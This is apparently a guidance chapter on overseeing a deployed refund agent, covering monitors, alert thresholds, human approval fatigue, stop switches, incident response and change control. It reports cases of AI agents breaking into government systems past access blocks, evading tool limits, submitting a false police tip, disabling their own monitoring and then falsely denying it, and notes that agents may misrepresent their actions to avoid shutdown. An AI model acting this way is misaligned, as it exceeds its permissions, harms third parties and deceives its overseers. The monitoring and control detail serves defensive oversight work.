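In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those it judges dangerous. When Apollo Research attacked this check with synthetic examples of harmful actions, it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update to a monitor therefore needs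 testing on old attacks as well as new ones.

By contrast, OpenAI's monitoring service for developers runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the service stops the conversation. *Misalignment monitoring* describes other limits that a deployer could easily overlook. The service covers requests through one of OpenAI's interfaces but not through an older one. On the covered interface, it can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer's software preserves the context in certain ways. Otherwise, it only sends an alert. An alert may give no reason, doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong, and doesn't replace a full log. A shop that sees "monitoring included" in a contract should ask which requests the service covers and whether it can stop a payment.

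The refund agent needs all three methods because they miss different things. Fixed thresholds protect the payment limits, anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns across many requests, and a model reads individual conversations.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

An agent can be wrong about its own actions without trying to mislead anyone. For example, if a payment confirmation gets lost, a refund agent may report that the refund failed even though the customer has the money. In a more troubling case, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

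The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. Each night, the shop compares the agent's payment reports with the payment service's records. If the agent reported 1,612 payments and the service recorded 1,615, someone has to account for the three unreported payments. The shop also compares the agent's stated plans with its actions, for example by checking that it opened a photograph it reported inspecting.

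The monitoring system runs under separate credentials that the agent can't use, and only the head of security can approve a change to its rules. Even so, a lack of alerts could mean either that nothing is wrong or that alerting has been disabled, so the system creates a harmless test event every ten minutes that should cause an alert. If the alert doesn't arrive, a separate program phones the person on call.

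### How many alerts staff can handle

Suppose 0.1% of the agent's 2,000 daily runs are seriously bad, for example because the agent followed a hidden instruction or revealed another customer's data. That makes two bad runs a day, separate from the ordinary misjudgements that reviewers find by sampling. An alarm catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- Real alerts: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 a day
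- False alerts: 0.02 × 1,998 ≈ 40 a day

Staff see about 42 alerts a day, of which about two are real. There are 999 good runs for every bad one, so most alerts are false even though the alarm wrongly flags only a small share of good runs. For half the alerts to be real, the alarm could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of good runs.

False alerts also make people less careful. Research on automation distinguishes relying on a system too much from ignoring a useful one, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes false alarms as a common cause of the latter. A clerk who has found nothing in 20 alerts has good reason to skim the next one, even though it may be real.

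The shop can adjust the alarm's threshold or add a second check. The table assumes that each alert takes five minutes to review, and that the second check keeps 90% of real alerts and removes 90% of false ones.

| Setting | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Alerts a day | Review time | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 2% | 42 | 3.5 hours | 1 in 10 days |
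| Stricter threshold | 80% | 0.5% | 12 | 1 hour | 4 in 10 days |
| Looser threshold | 99% | 5% | 102 | 8.5 hours | 1 in 50 days |
| Original threshold and second check | 85.5% | 0.2% | 6 | 30 minutes | 3 in 10 days |

Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one saves about $100 of staff time a day but misses three more bad runs every ten days, so the shop saves roughly $335 for each extra bad run missed. The stricter threshold therefore makes sense for wrong payments, which cost at most $100 each, but not for leaks of customers' data, so the shop sets a different threshold for each.

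The second check seems better than the stricter threshold in every respect, but this depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both tend to flag honest but unusual messages, the second might remove only 60% of the false alerts, and staff would see about 18 a day instead of 6.

Random sampling is much better at measuring ordinary errors than at finding serious ones, which are rarer. A daily random sample of 100 runs would include a seriously bad one only about once in ten days, and one that the alarm had missed about once in 200 days. The shop can also review runs that look suspicious. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for models. The shop reviews 20 such conversations a day, but leaves them out of its error rate, which would otherwise look too high. These conversations are more likely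 to reveal wrong refusals than wrong payments, because customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom get angry.

With the original threshold, the 42 alerts, 100 random reviews and 20 chosen reviews take about 13.5 hours and cost $540 a day. That is about a tenth of the staff time the agent saves, and the shop should have included this review time in the case for using an agent.

### How well people approve actions

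The refund agent's 160 daily recommendations on larger refunds also need a clerk's approval. At two minutes each, these approvals take 5 hours and 20 minutes and cost about $213 a day. Whether they are worth it depends on how many errors the clerks catch. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends paying eight claims a day, at $240 each. Catching 80% of them would save the shop about $1,500 a day, but catching 14% would save about $270, only slightly more than the clerks' time costs.

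Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are more revealing, because by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

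Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

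The model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human review would have added little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed. Together, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. A shop that has a clerk review what a model allows can't assume that the clerk will find what the model missed.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own at stake. Refund clerks who know the products and answer for their decisions might do considerably better.

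Other research partly supports that hope. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

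Still, expertise doesn't remove every reason people leave an AI's errors uncorrected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The first cause is easy to fix. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to decline it, some clerks will approve doubtful claims at the end of a long day, so the shop makes both choices equally quick.

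*Trusting the Tool* reviews research that suggests two further changes. People rely less on an AI's advice when they have to decide before seeing it, so the shop keeps hiding the recommendation for some cases, as it did during the suggestion stage. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when people can easily check the answer, so clerks see the customer's photograph beside a picture of an undamaged lamp instead of a persuasive paragraph justifying the agent's recommendation.

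Deciding first doesn't solve the problem completely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. The experiment measured only this kind of error, not how often people overlook a problem because the AI didn't mention it. A clerk could easily overlook that a customer had already received store credit if the agent didn't point it out.

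### Auditing approvals with known-bad requests

The shop can't tell from approval rates alone whether its clerks are careful. If they approve 97% of recommendations, the agent may be right 97% of the time. The shop therefore inserts requests it knows are wrong, much as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Each day, the system adds four false cases to the 160 real ones. In one, the photograph shows a different lamp. In another, the refund is larger than the price. The payment service blocks these refunds, whatever the clerk decides. Clerks know that the shop does this, but not which cases are false. The false cases have to look ordinary, or the clerks will learn to recognise them.

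After 30 days, the shop has results from 120 false cases. If clerks caught 96 of them, their catch rate is 80%, give or take about seven percentage points. Four clerks who share the work would have only 30 results each, with a margin of about 14 points, too wide to rank them fairly. The shop uses the results to improve the screen and the workload. If it punished clerks for misses, they would probably start declining honest claims to be safe, so it also tracks how many good recommendations they refuse.

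If clerks miss more false cases late in a shift, shorter turns may help. Four clerks would each handle about 40 approvals a day. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50, but attention may fall at a different point for refunds.

The alarm needs the same kind of audit. The shop can't calculate the alarm's 95% catch rate from live requests alone, because it doesn't know how many bad runs went undetected. The security team therefore replays known attacks against a copy of the agent that uses the mock payment service, and counts how many trigger an alert.

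### Approving each action or supervising

Some people conclude from this evidence that approval of each action is a poor control, and that a person should watch the agent and intervene when necessary. Data on experienced users show that many of them work this way. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over the same period of learning, interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

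Anthropic reads this as a change in the method of oversight, from approving steps beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in eleven. The data can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so many interruptions may have had little to do with safety.

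Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

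People also seem to review plans better than individual commands. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Users may also reject plans over matters of taste, so the gap doesn't measure safety directly. Still, it suggests that an organisation should ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions where it can.

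The strongest argument for approving each action is that intervention can come too late. Supervision suits a coding agent that works for half an hour on files the user can restore. But a refund takes seconds, and by the time a supervisor notices a wrong payment, the customer has the money. If no one can act between the agent's decision and its irreversible effect, the supervisor can only prevent later mistakes.

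The shop uses both methods. It still requires a clerk to approve each of the 160 larger refunds, which are few enough to examine and large enough to justify the time. Staff supervise the 1,800 small ones through alerts and samples, and any staff member can pause the agent. If clerks catch fewer than half the false cases in the audits for two months, despite shorter turns and a better screen, the shop should stop treating their approval as a safeguard and have staff decide the larger refunds without the agent's recommendation.

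## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and handling incidents

Any member of the refund, product or security teams may pause the refund agent without asking first, but a pause isn't always the best response. If the photograph sub-agent starts misdescribing lamps, the shop can remove the refund agent's access to it and let the refund agent continue with claims that need no photograph.

### Matching the response to the fault

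The shop has five responses, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the shop does | Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Lowers the rate limit | Unusual volume, with no clear errors yet | Claims for one lamp triple in a morning |
| Restrict tools | Removes one tool or permission | A fault confined to one tool or type of request | The photograph sub-agent describes the wrong products |
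| Pause | Blocks new work and payments but keeps the agent's memory | Serious errors with an unknown cause | The agent pays claims that staff had declined |
| Isolate | Cuts the agent's connections and preserves it for study | A suspected attack | A hidden instruction has altered the agent's memory |
| End | Ends all its processes and revokes its credentials | An agent that keeps acting after a pause, or a stolen credential | Payments continue under the agent's identity |

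An agent that the shop has ended can return later with new credentials, whereas retirement is permanent.

The right response can change as a fault develops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a small flaw that makes several agents replan and hand tasks to each other repeatedly, until they strain the system. Some then produce made-up results, which other agents accept as true. Eventually one agent selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions to the others. Slowing the agents might have been enough at the start, but by the end the organisation would have to isolate all of them.

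The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter version that the company uses in its internal tests, where a classifier looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

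Automatic stops suit only alarms that are rarely wrong. The shop's alarm for seriously bad runs produces about 40 false alerts a day. If each one paused the agent for an hour, the agent would hardly ever run, so a person reviews those alerts before the agent is paused. An alarm for an impossible rate of payments can safely pause the agent without review.

### Why the stop mechanism must be outside the agent

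Suppose someone who controls the personal assistant OpenClaw by chat sees it deleting the wrong emails and types "stop". The message goes to the malfunctioning agent itself, which might not read it until it has finished the current batch, or might misinterpret it. An attacker who controls the agent can make it ignore the message. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

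Moving the stop button to a separate program on the same computer only partly solves this, because OpenClaw can run with its user's permissions and could then alter or close that program. The user needs to be able to stop OpenClaw from a place it can't access, for example by revoking its connection at the email provider.

The shop's main stop switch is in the payment service. When a clerk uses it, the service rejects every payment from the agent's identity, whether or not the agent responds. The agent has no permission to change the service's settings. A second switch, on the platform, ends the agent's processes. The shop needs both, because an agent that can't pay could still email hundreds of customers promising refunds. Relying on the platform switch alone would be risky, because some platforms can't stop one agent without stopping them all.

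### What keeps running after a stop

Ending the agent's main process doesn't necessarily end the work it has started.

| What may remain | What it can still do | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Finish their tasks and call other services | Ends every process with the same run number |
| Queued jobs | Send payments and emails that the agent requested before the stop | Freezes both queues until a clerk has checked them |
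| Scheduled jobs and automatic restarts | Start the agent again a minute later | Disables them before ending the process |
| Live credentials | Let anyone who holds them act as the agent | Revokes them, and has each connected system reject the agent's identity |

Software that automatically restarts crashed programs will also restart an agent that someone has deliberately stopped, because it treats the agent as crashed. These automatic restarts are easy to forget because they are normally useful. Engineers install them so that nobody has to be called when an ordinary program crashes at night.

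The shop blocks payments first, then disables restarts, revokes credentials and ends the sub-agents. Revoking the main credential may leave tokens the agent has already passed on still working, but the sub-agents' tokens expire after one minute. Staff then watch the payment service's record for ten minutes. Any new request from the agent's identity means something is still running or someone else has a credential.

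### Fifteen minutes of runaway payments

Suppose an update to the order database reopens thousands of $100 claims that staff had declined. The agent begins paying them at its maximum rate of 10 a minute, so the shop loses $1,000 a minute. Every payment passes the payment service's checks because the case is open, the order matches and the shop hasn't refunded it before.

An alert goes off when the agent makes 40 payments in five minutes. It normally handles about six small requests in that time, and would handle about 19 at three times the usual rate. The fault sets off the alert after four minutes. The person on call takes six minutes to answer and open the dashboard, then five more to stop the agent. In those 15 minutes, the agent makes 150 payments and the shop loses $15,000. The daily spending cap alone would have stopped the payments only after 75 minutes, when the shop had lost $75,000.

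The shop lost $11,000 of the $15,000 after the alert. If the payment service had paused the agent when the alert went off, the shop would have lost $4,000. A false alarm that pauses the agent for an hour costs about $225 in staff time, so the shop makes this pause automatic.

The same comparison helps a clerk who isn't sure what an alert means. If the alert signals a runaway fault, investigating for ten minutes while the agent runs would cost $10,000, so pausing first is worthwhile even if the chance of such a fault is only one in 40. A clerk who has to justify every needless pause to an annoyed manager won't think pausing is worthwhile, so the shop doesn't criticise people for needless pauses.

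### Undoing what the agent did

The agencies advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency when they deploy agents. The shop should therefore decide before launch how it would undo each type of action the agent can take.

Restoring a saved state works for files and databases. If an agent corrupts customer records at 10:40, the organisation can restore the copy from 10:00, but this also erases 40 minutes of genuine changes. A log of every change lets staff reverse only the agent's entries, provided nobody has since relied on them. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent itself, so operators can return to one that behaved well. The agent's memory must also be restored to an earlier state, because a poisoned note in it could make the old version repeat the fault.

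Some actions are safe only if they are completed together. For example, an agent that moves stock between two warehouses has to reduce one count and increase the other. A database can group the two changes in a transaction, so that it makes both or neither. If the agent fails after the first change, the database discards that change.

A transaction can't include an email or a payment handled by another company, so the agent's software should leave those steps until last. For a refund, it first saves the decision, then requests the payment, and emails the customer only after the payment service confirms the payment. Each refund has a unique number, and the payment service pays only once for each number, so the software can repeat the request without paying twice if a confirmation gets lost.

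When an organisation can't undo an action, it has to compensate with a second one. It can correct a misleading email with another email, or pay a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused. For the 150 wrong payments, the shop can write to the customers and ask for the money back. If a third repay it, the shop recovers $5,000, and at ten minutes per customer the work costs $1,000. But the list of recipients must be right, because demanding repayment from an honest customer is a new error. The shop therefore has staff approve the list and doesn't let the agent send the letters.

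A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If the payment service held each small refund for 30 minutes, the shop could stop the agent after 15 minutes, cancel all 150 payments and lose nothing. The agent could still settle most requests within its one-hour target. However, every honest customer would wait longer, and a fault that nobody noticed for half an hour would still cost money. The delay is probably worth it for an agent that can act this quickly.

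### Work left half finished

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. If someone stops the refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has closed the case, a clerk may see the open case and send store credit for the same lamp. The consequences can be more serious in a hospital, where a scheduling agent might be stopped after cancelling 30 appointments but before booking the replacements.

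For a mild fault, the shop can let the agent finish its current cases and give it no new ones. Each case takes two minutes, so at the usual 1.25 small requests a minute, only two or three are in progress at once, and they finish in about two minutes. During the runaway fault, waiting those two minutes would cost $2,000. Stopping the agent immediately would leave about 20 cases for clerks to check, which would take 100 minutes and cost about $67. To find these cases, a program compares the agent's case records with the payment service's and lists the differences.

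Someone or something else also has to do the agent's work while the agent is stopped. A fallback service, such as a fixed program or a team of clerks, does the same job more simply. The agencies recommend designing agents so that part of the service continues when some functions fail. At the shop, ordinary software acknowledges each request, checks the order and tells the customer to expect a delay. It can also pay the simplest claims, such as those for orders that the shop cancelled before dispatch, and clerks handle the rest.

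The shop won't always choose when the agent stops. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Anthropic suddenly disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users in June 2026, in response to a White House directive of 12 June that banned foreign nationals from using them. A deployer using one of these models as the fallback for the other would have lost both at once. A fallback model should therefore come from a different supplier and already have passed the agent's tests.

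Staff are a limited fallback as well. Six spare clerks working eight hours each can handle only 576 of the 1,620 requests the agent normally settles in a day, so the backlog would grow by more than 1,000 a day. The shop could tolerate that for an afternoon, but after a week it would have about 7,000 unanswered requests, and the owner would be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone had repaired it.

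### Stop drills

The agencies advise organisations to test their incident plans and teams regularly. The rehearsal before launch showed only that a clerk could stop the agent within five minutes of deciding to. A stop drill covers everything from the start of a fault to the return of normal service.

The shop holds a drill every three months, and at least one a year takes place at night without warning. The security team places test orders with the shop's own payment cards, then makes the agent refund 40 of them at $1 each within five minutes. The payments are real, so the drill tests the live alert and switch, but the money returns to the shop. The shop turns off the automatic pause for this drill to measure how quickly people would act if the pause failed.

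| What to measure | Example result | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| From the fault to the alert | 4 minutes | Accept it |
| From the alert to a person's response | 6 minutes | Call two people at once |
| From the response to the stop | 5 minutes | Put the switch on the first screen |
| Payments after the stop | 3 from the queue | Freeze the queue with the same switch |
| Parts still running after ten minutes | One scheduled job | Add the job to the stop procedure |
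| Half-finished cases that staff found | 4 of 5 | Correct the program that lists them |
| From the stop to a working fallback | 25 minutes | Train a second shift |

The time each step took matters more than the total. In this example, a faster alert would save little, while reaching a person two minutes sooner would save $2,000 in a real fault. Different people should take part in each drill, because if the same engineer always completes it in four minutes, the results don't show how the clerk on duty on a Sunday night would do.

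### The incident procedure

After the stop, the owner leads the response in six steps. The steps overlap, but staff should not skip ahead to a restart.

1. **Contain.** Staff stop the harm with the mildest response that works, and check that sub-agents, queues and credentials have stopped too.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone repairs or restarts the agent, the security team copies its memory, logs, instructions and version numbers. Ending a process can erase its memory, so if a pause is enough to stop the harm, it is better to pause first.
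3. **Identify who was affected.** The shop looks at everything the agent did since it last behaved correctly, including refusals and emails.
4. **Notify.** The shop tells the customers, the supplier and the payment provider, and the authorities where the law requires it.
5. **Find the cause.** The team establishes what went wrong and why each control failed to prevent it.
6. **Decide whether to restart.** The owner decides, together with the head of security if an attack was possible.

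The third step is harder than it seems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this set only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

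Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Checking a search against known cases is sensible, but four are too few to prove much, because a search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. For a stronger test, the shop can plant 50 altered refund records before its own search and count how many the search finds.

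For the fifth step, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that examines how people, software and controls interacted instead of looking for one broken part. The database update was the immediate cause of the runaway payments, but CAST would also lead the team to ask why the payment service accepted claims that staff had already declined, and why the database team didn't know that an agent acted on its records. If the shop only reversed the update, a later update could cause the same fault.

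Before a restart, the team replays the incident on a copy of the agent with the mock payment service. The agent also gets new credentials and a clean memory, and handles only 5% of requests at first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic set similar conditions for its staff. After its models took unauthorised actions, the company paused some AI training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. If the shop can't find the cause of an incident, the agent should only make recommendations when it returns, since its next failure may look different.

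### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to study public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament.

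According to the case's entry in the AI Incident Database (*government of australia*), the agent bypassed repeated access blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

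| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
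| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, whose system was still vulnerable. That delay is harder to excuse than the weeks it took to find one incident among billions of runs. OpenAI then sent the notice at 2:42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have avoided the second delay. The shop keeps a named security contact for each supplier and connected system, and treats a notice as delivered only when a person has replied.

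Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox. Albanese ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to AI-related cyber incidents and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. According to Information Age, the case has strengthened the government's plans for AI safety legislation in 2027.

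The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to people by default. The breach might not have happened if software outside the agent had paused it after, say, three refused attempts to open restricted data, and a researcher had then had to decide whether it should continue.

### The Philadelphia tip and Anthropic's October review

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page was on a police site for unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's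 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. This was 81 days after Claude submitted the false tip. The police site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police nevertheless called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). A tip can't be unsent, and a correction becomes less useful with each week of delay because detectives may already have acted on the false information.

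Two days after that notification, Anthropic published a wider review. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour it found into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
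- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. It didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check these judgements.

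*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the tool that made all these actions possible, so it works even if the model ignores its instructions. The classifier Anthropic introduced in August would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because it checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, and this model had been sent to real web pages on purpose. The suspension covers evaluations, but the review also found unintended actions in Anthropic's everyday internal use. Agents that need the web for their work require a narrower control, such as approval before they submit any form.

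## Approving changes to a live agent

Repairing a fault usually means changing the agent, and any change can undermine the test results the shop relied on to approve it. But most changes have nothing to do with faults, and the shop makes only some of them itself.

### What can change and who changes it

| What changes | Example at the shop | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version asks customers for fewer photographs | Supplier, or the shop if it picks another model |
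| Instructions | The time limit for refunds goes from 30 days to 45 | Shop, or the agent if it may rewrite its own procedures |
| Tools | The payment service adds partial refunds | Tool provider |
| Permissions | The limit for unapproved refunds rises from $100 to $250 | Shop |
| Memory | The agent notes that one lamp often arrives broken | Agent |
| Data | The order database gets a new status for returned parcels | Another team at the shop |
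| Connected agents | The photograph sub-agent gets a new model | The sub-agent's supplier |
| Users | Wholesale customers start to use the agent | Shop, or the customers themselves |
| Purpose | Clerks start sending the agent warranty claims | Shop staff, often without a formal decision |

The shop can review its own changes before making them, but it often learns of other people's changes afterwards. In the runaway payments example, a database team caused the fault with an update because it didn't know an agent acted on its records. Changes to connected agents are even harder to notice. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* points out that agents using the Agent2Agent Protocol don't have to reveal their plans, tools or prompts. This lets companies connect their agents without giving away how they work, but it also makes those agents difficult to verify. If the photograph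 sub-agent gets a new model, the shop may notice only that its descriptions have become shorter.

An agent's purpose may change while its model, instructions and permissions stay the same. For example, clerks might start sending it warranty claims, though nobody has tested it on them. The owner can find such changes by comparing a monthly sample of requests with the purpose statement.

### A record of the whole configuration

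To check whether the live agent is still the one it approved, the shop needs a record of everything that determines the agent's behaviour. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* proposes a format for such a record, in which each prompt, model, tool and policy is a separate item. Every edit creates a new revision with its own identifier, and nobody can overwrite an earlier one. A release baseline lists the revision of every item in one release.

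The refund agent's seventh baseline, for example, might combine revision 12 of its instructions, revision 4 of the refund policy, revision 5 of its permissions and one numbered version of the model. If a customer disputes a decision from March, the shop can look up the baseline that was live at the time. If a release goes wrong, the shop can restore the whole earlier baseline, so that old instructions don't run with a tool they were not written for.

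The baseline is useful only if the live agent follows it. Some suppliers let software request whichever version of a model or prompt is newest, and OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* presents this as a convenience. An edit can then reach customers as soon as somebody saves it, so the shop's software requests exact version numbers wherever the supplier allows it.

ACM also records the dependencies between items, so a program can flag every item that may need rechecking after a change. In a test configuration with 11 items, a model update affected five items and a small local change affected two. In a second configuration, with 13 items, a program that checked only direct dependents found six of the nine affected items. ACM also checked indirect dependents and found all nine.

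The second configuration was built to contain such indirect links, so we can't tell from this result how often a simple check would fail in practice. The program is also limited to links that somebody has recorded. If nobody at the shop had recorded that the refund agent relies on the order database, the update that reopened declined claims would not have triggered a warning.

### Record, retest or new launch decision

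The shop doesn't need a full launch review for every edit. It sorts changes by asking two questions:

1. Could the change let the agent do something, affect someone or lose an amount that its approval did not allow for? If so, it is a material change and needs a new launch decision.
2. If not, could it alter any of the agent's decisions? If so, the agent needs a retest, and the owner decides on the results. Otherwise, a record is enough.

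If people disagree about an answer, the stricter treatment applies. The table sorts six changes to the refund agent.

| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new logo in the email template, which ordinary software adds after the agent has written its reply | Record | The agent never sees the logo |
| A new version of the same model | Retest | The agent's powers stay the same, but any decision could change |
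| A time limit for refunds of 45 days instead of 30 | Retest | Some correct answers change, so the team must update the test cases first |
| A new model in the photograph sub-agent | Retest of both agents together | The refund agent relies on its descriptions |
| A limit of $250 instead of $100 for unapproved refunds | New launch decision | The agent can lose more money, and clerks no longer check these claims |
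| Access for wholesale customers | New launch decision | The approval did not cover these customers or their larger orders |

Raising the limit to $250 changes one number in the payment service but affects several earlier decisions. The launch test covered only requests for up to $100, so it provides no evidence about larger claims, which may attract more determined fraudsters. A runaway fault would cost $2,500 a minute instead of $1,000, for a total of $10,000 instead of $4,000 before the automatic pause.

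The higher limit would also conflict with the daily cap. Suppose 100 of the 160 medium-sized requests are for $250 or less and average $170. They would add $17,000 to the $54,000 of small requests, for a total of $71,000 a day. The cap is $75,000, so the agent would stop on any day that was more than about 6% busier than usual. The shop would have to raise the cap as well, which would increase its largest possible loss.

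A team could avoid a launch decision by raising the limit by $10 a month, so the shop compares each new version with the one the finance director last approved, rather than with last month's.

Urgent changes need a faster route. If a tool is faulty, the shop can remove it immediately and test the agent afterwards. The agent still needs the test because it may start guessing if it can no longer see photographs. A supplier's security repair can also go live before testing is complete, but reviewers check extra decisions until the tests are finished.

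### Comparing versions case by case

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The shop keeps 1,000 unusually difficult cases for this purpose, including past errors, disputed claims and known attacks. The agent therefore fails on them much more often than on ordinary requests.

Suppose the old version of the agent passes 950 cases and the new one passes 960. This looks like a small improvement, but the new version may fail some cases that the old one passed, which reviewers can see only by comparing the results case by case.

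| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The new version fixed 30 faults and introduced 20, so half of its 40 faults are new. New faults can do more damage because staff have already adapted to the old ones, for example by sending certain claims straight to a clerk.

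The product team reads all 20 cases. Suppose 11 involve photographs of several objects, in six the agent refused a valid claim in Spanish, and in three it tried to pay a customer's third refund in 90 days without approval. Those three alone are enough to stop the release. The team might solve the photograph problem by sending such claims to staff.

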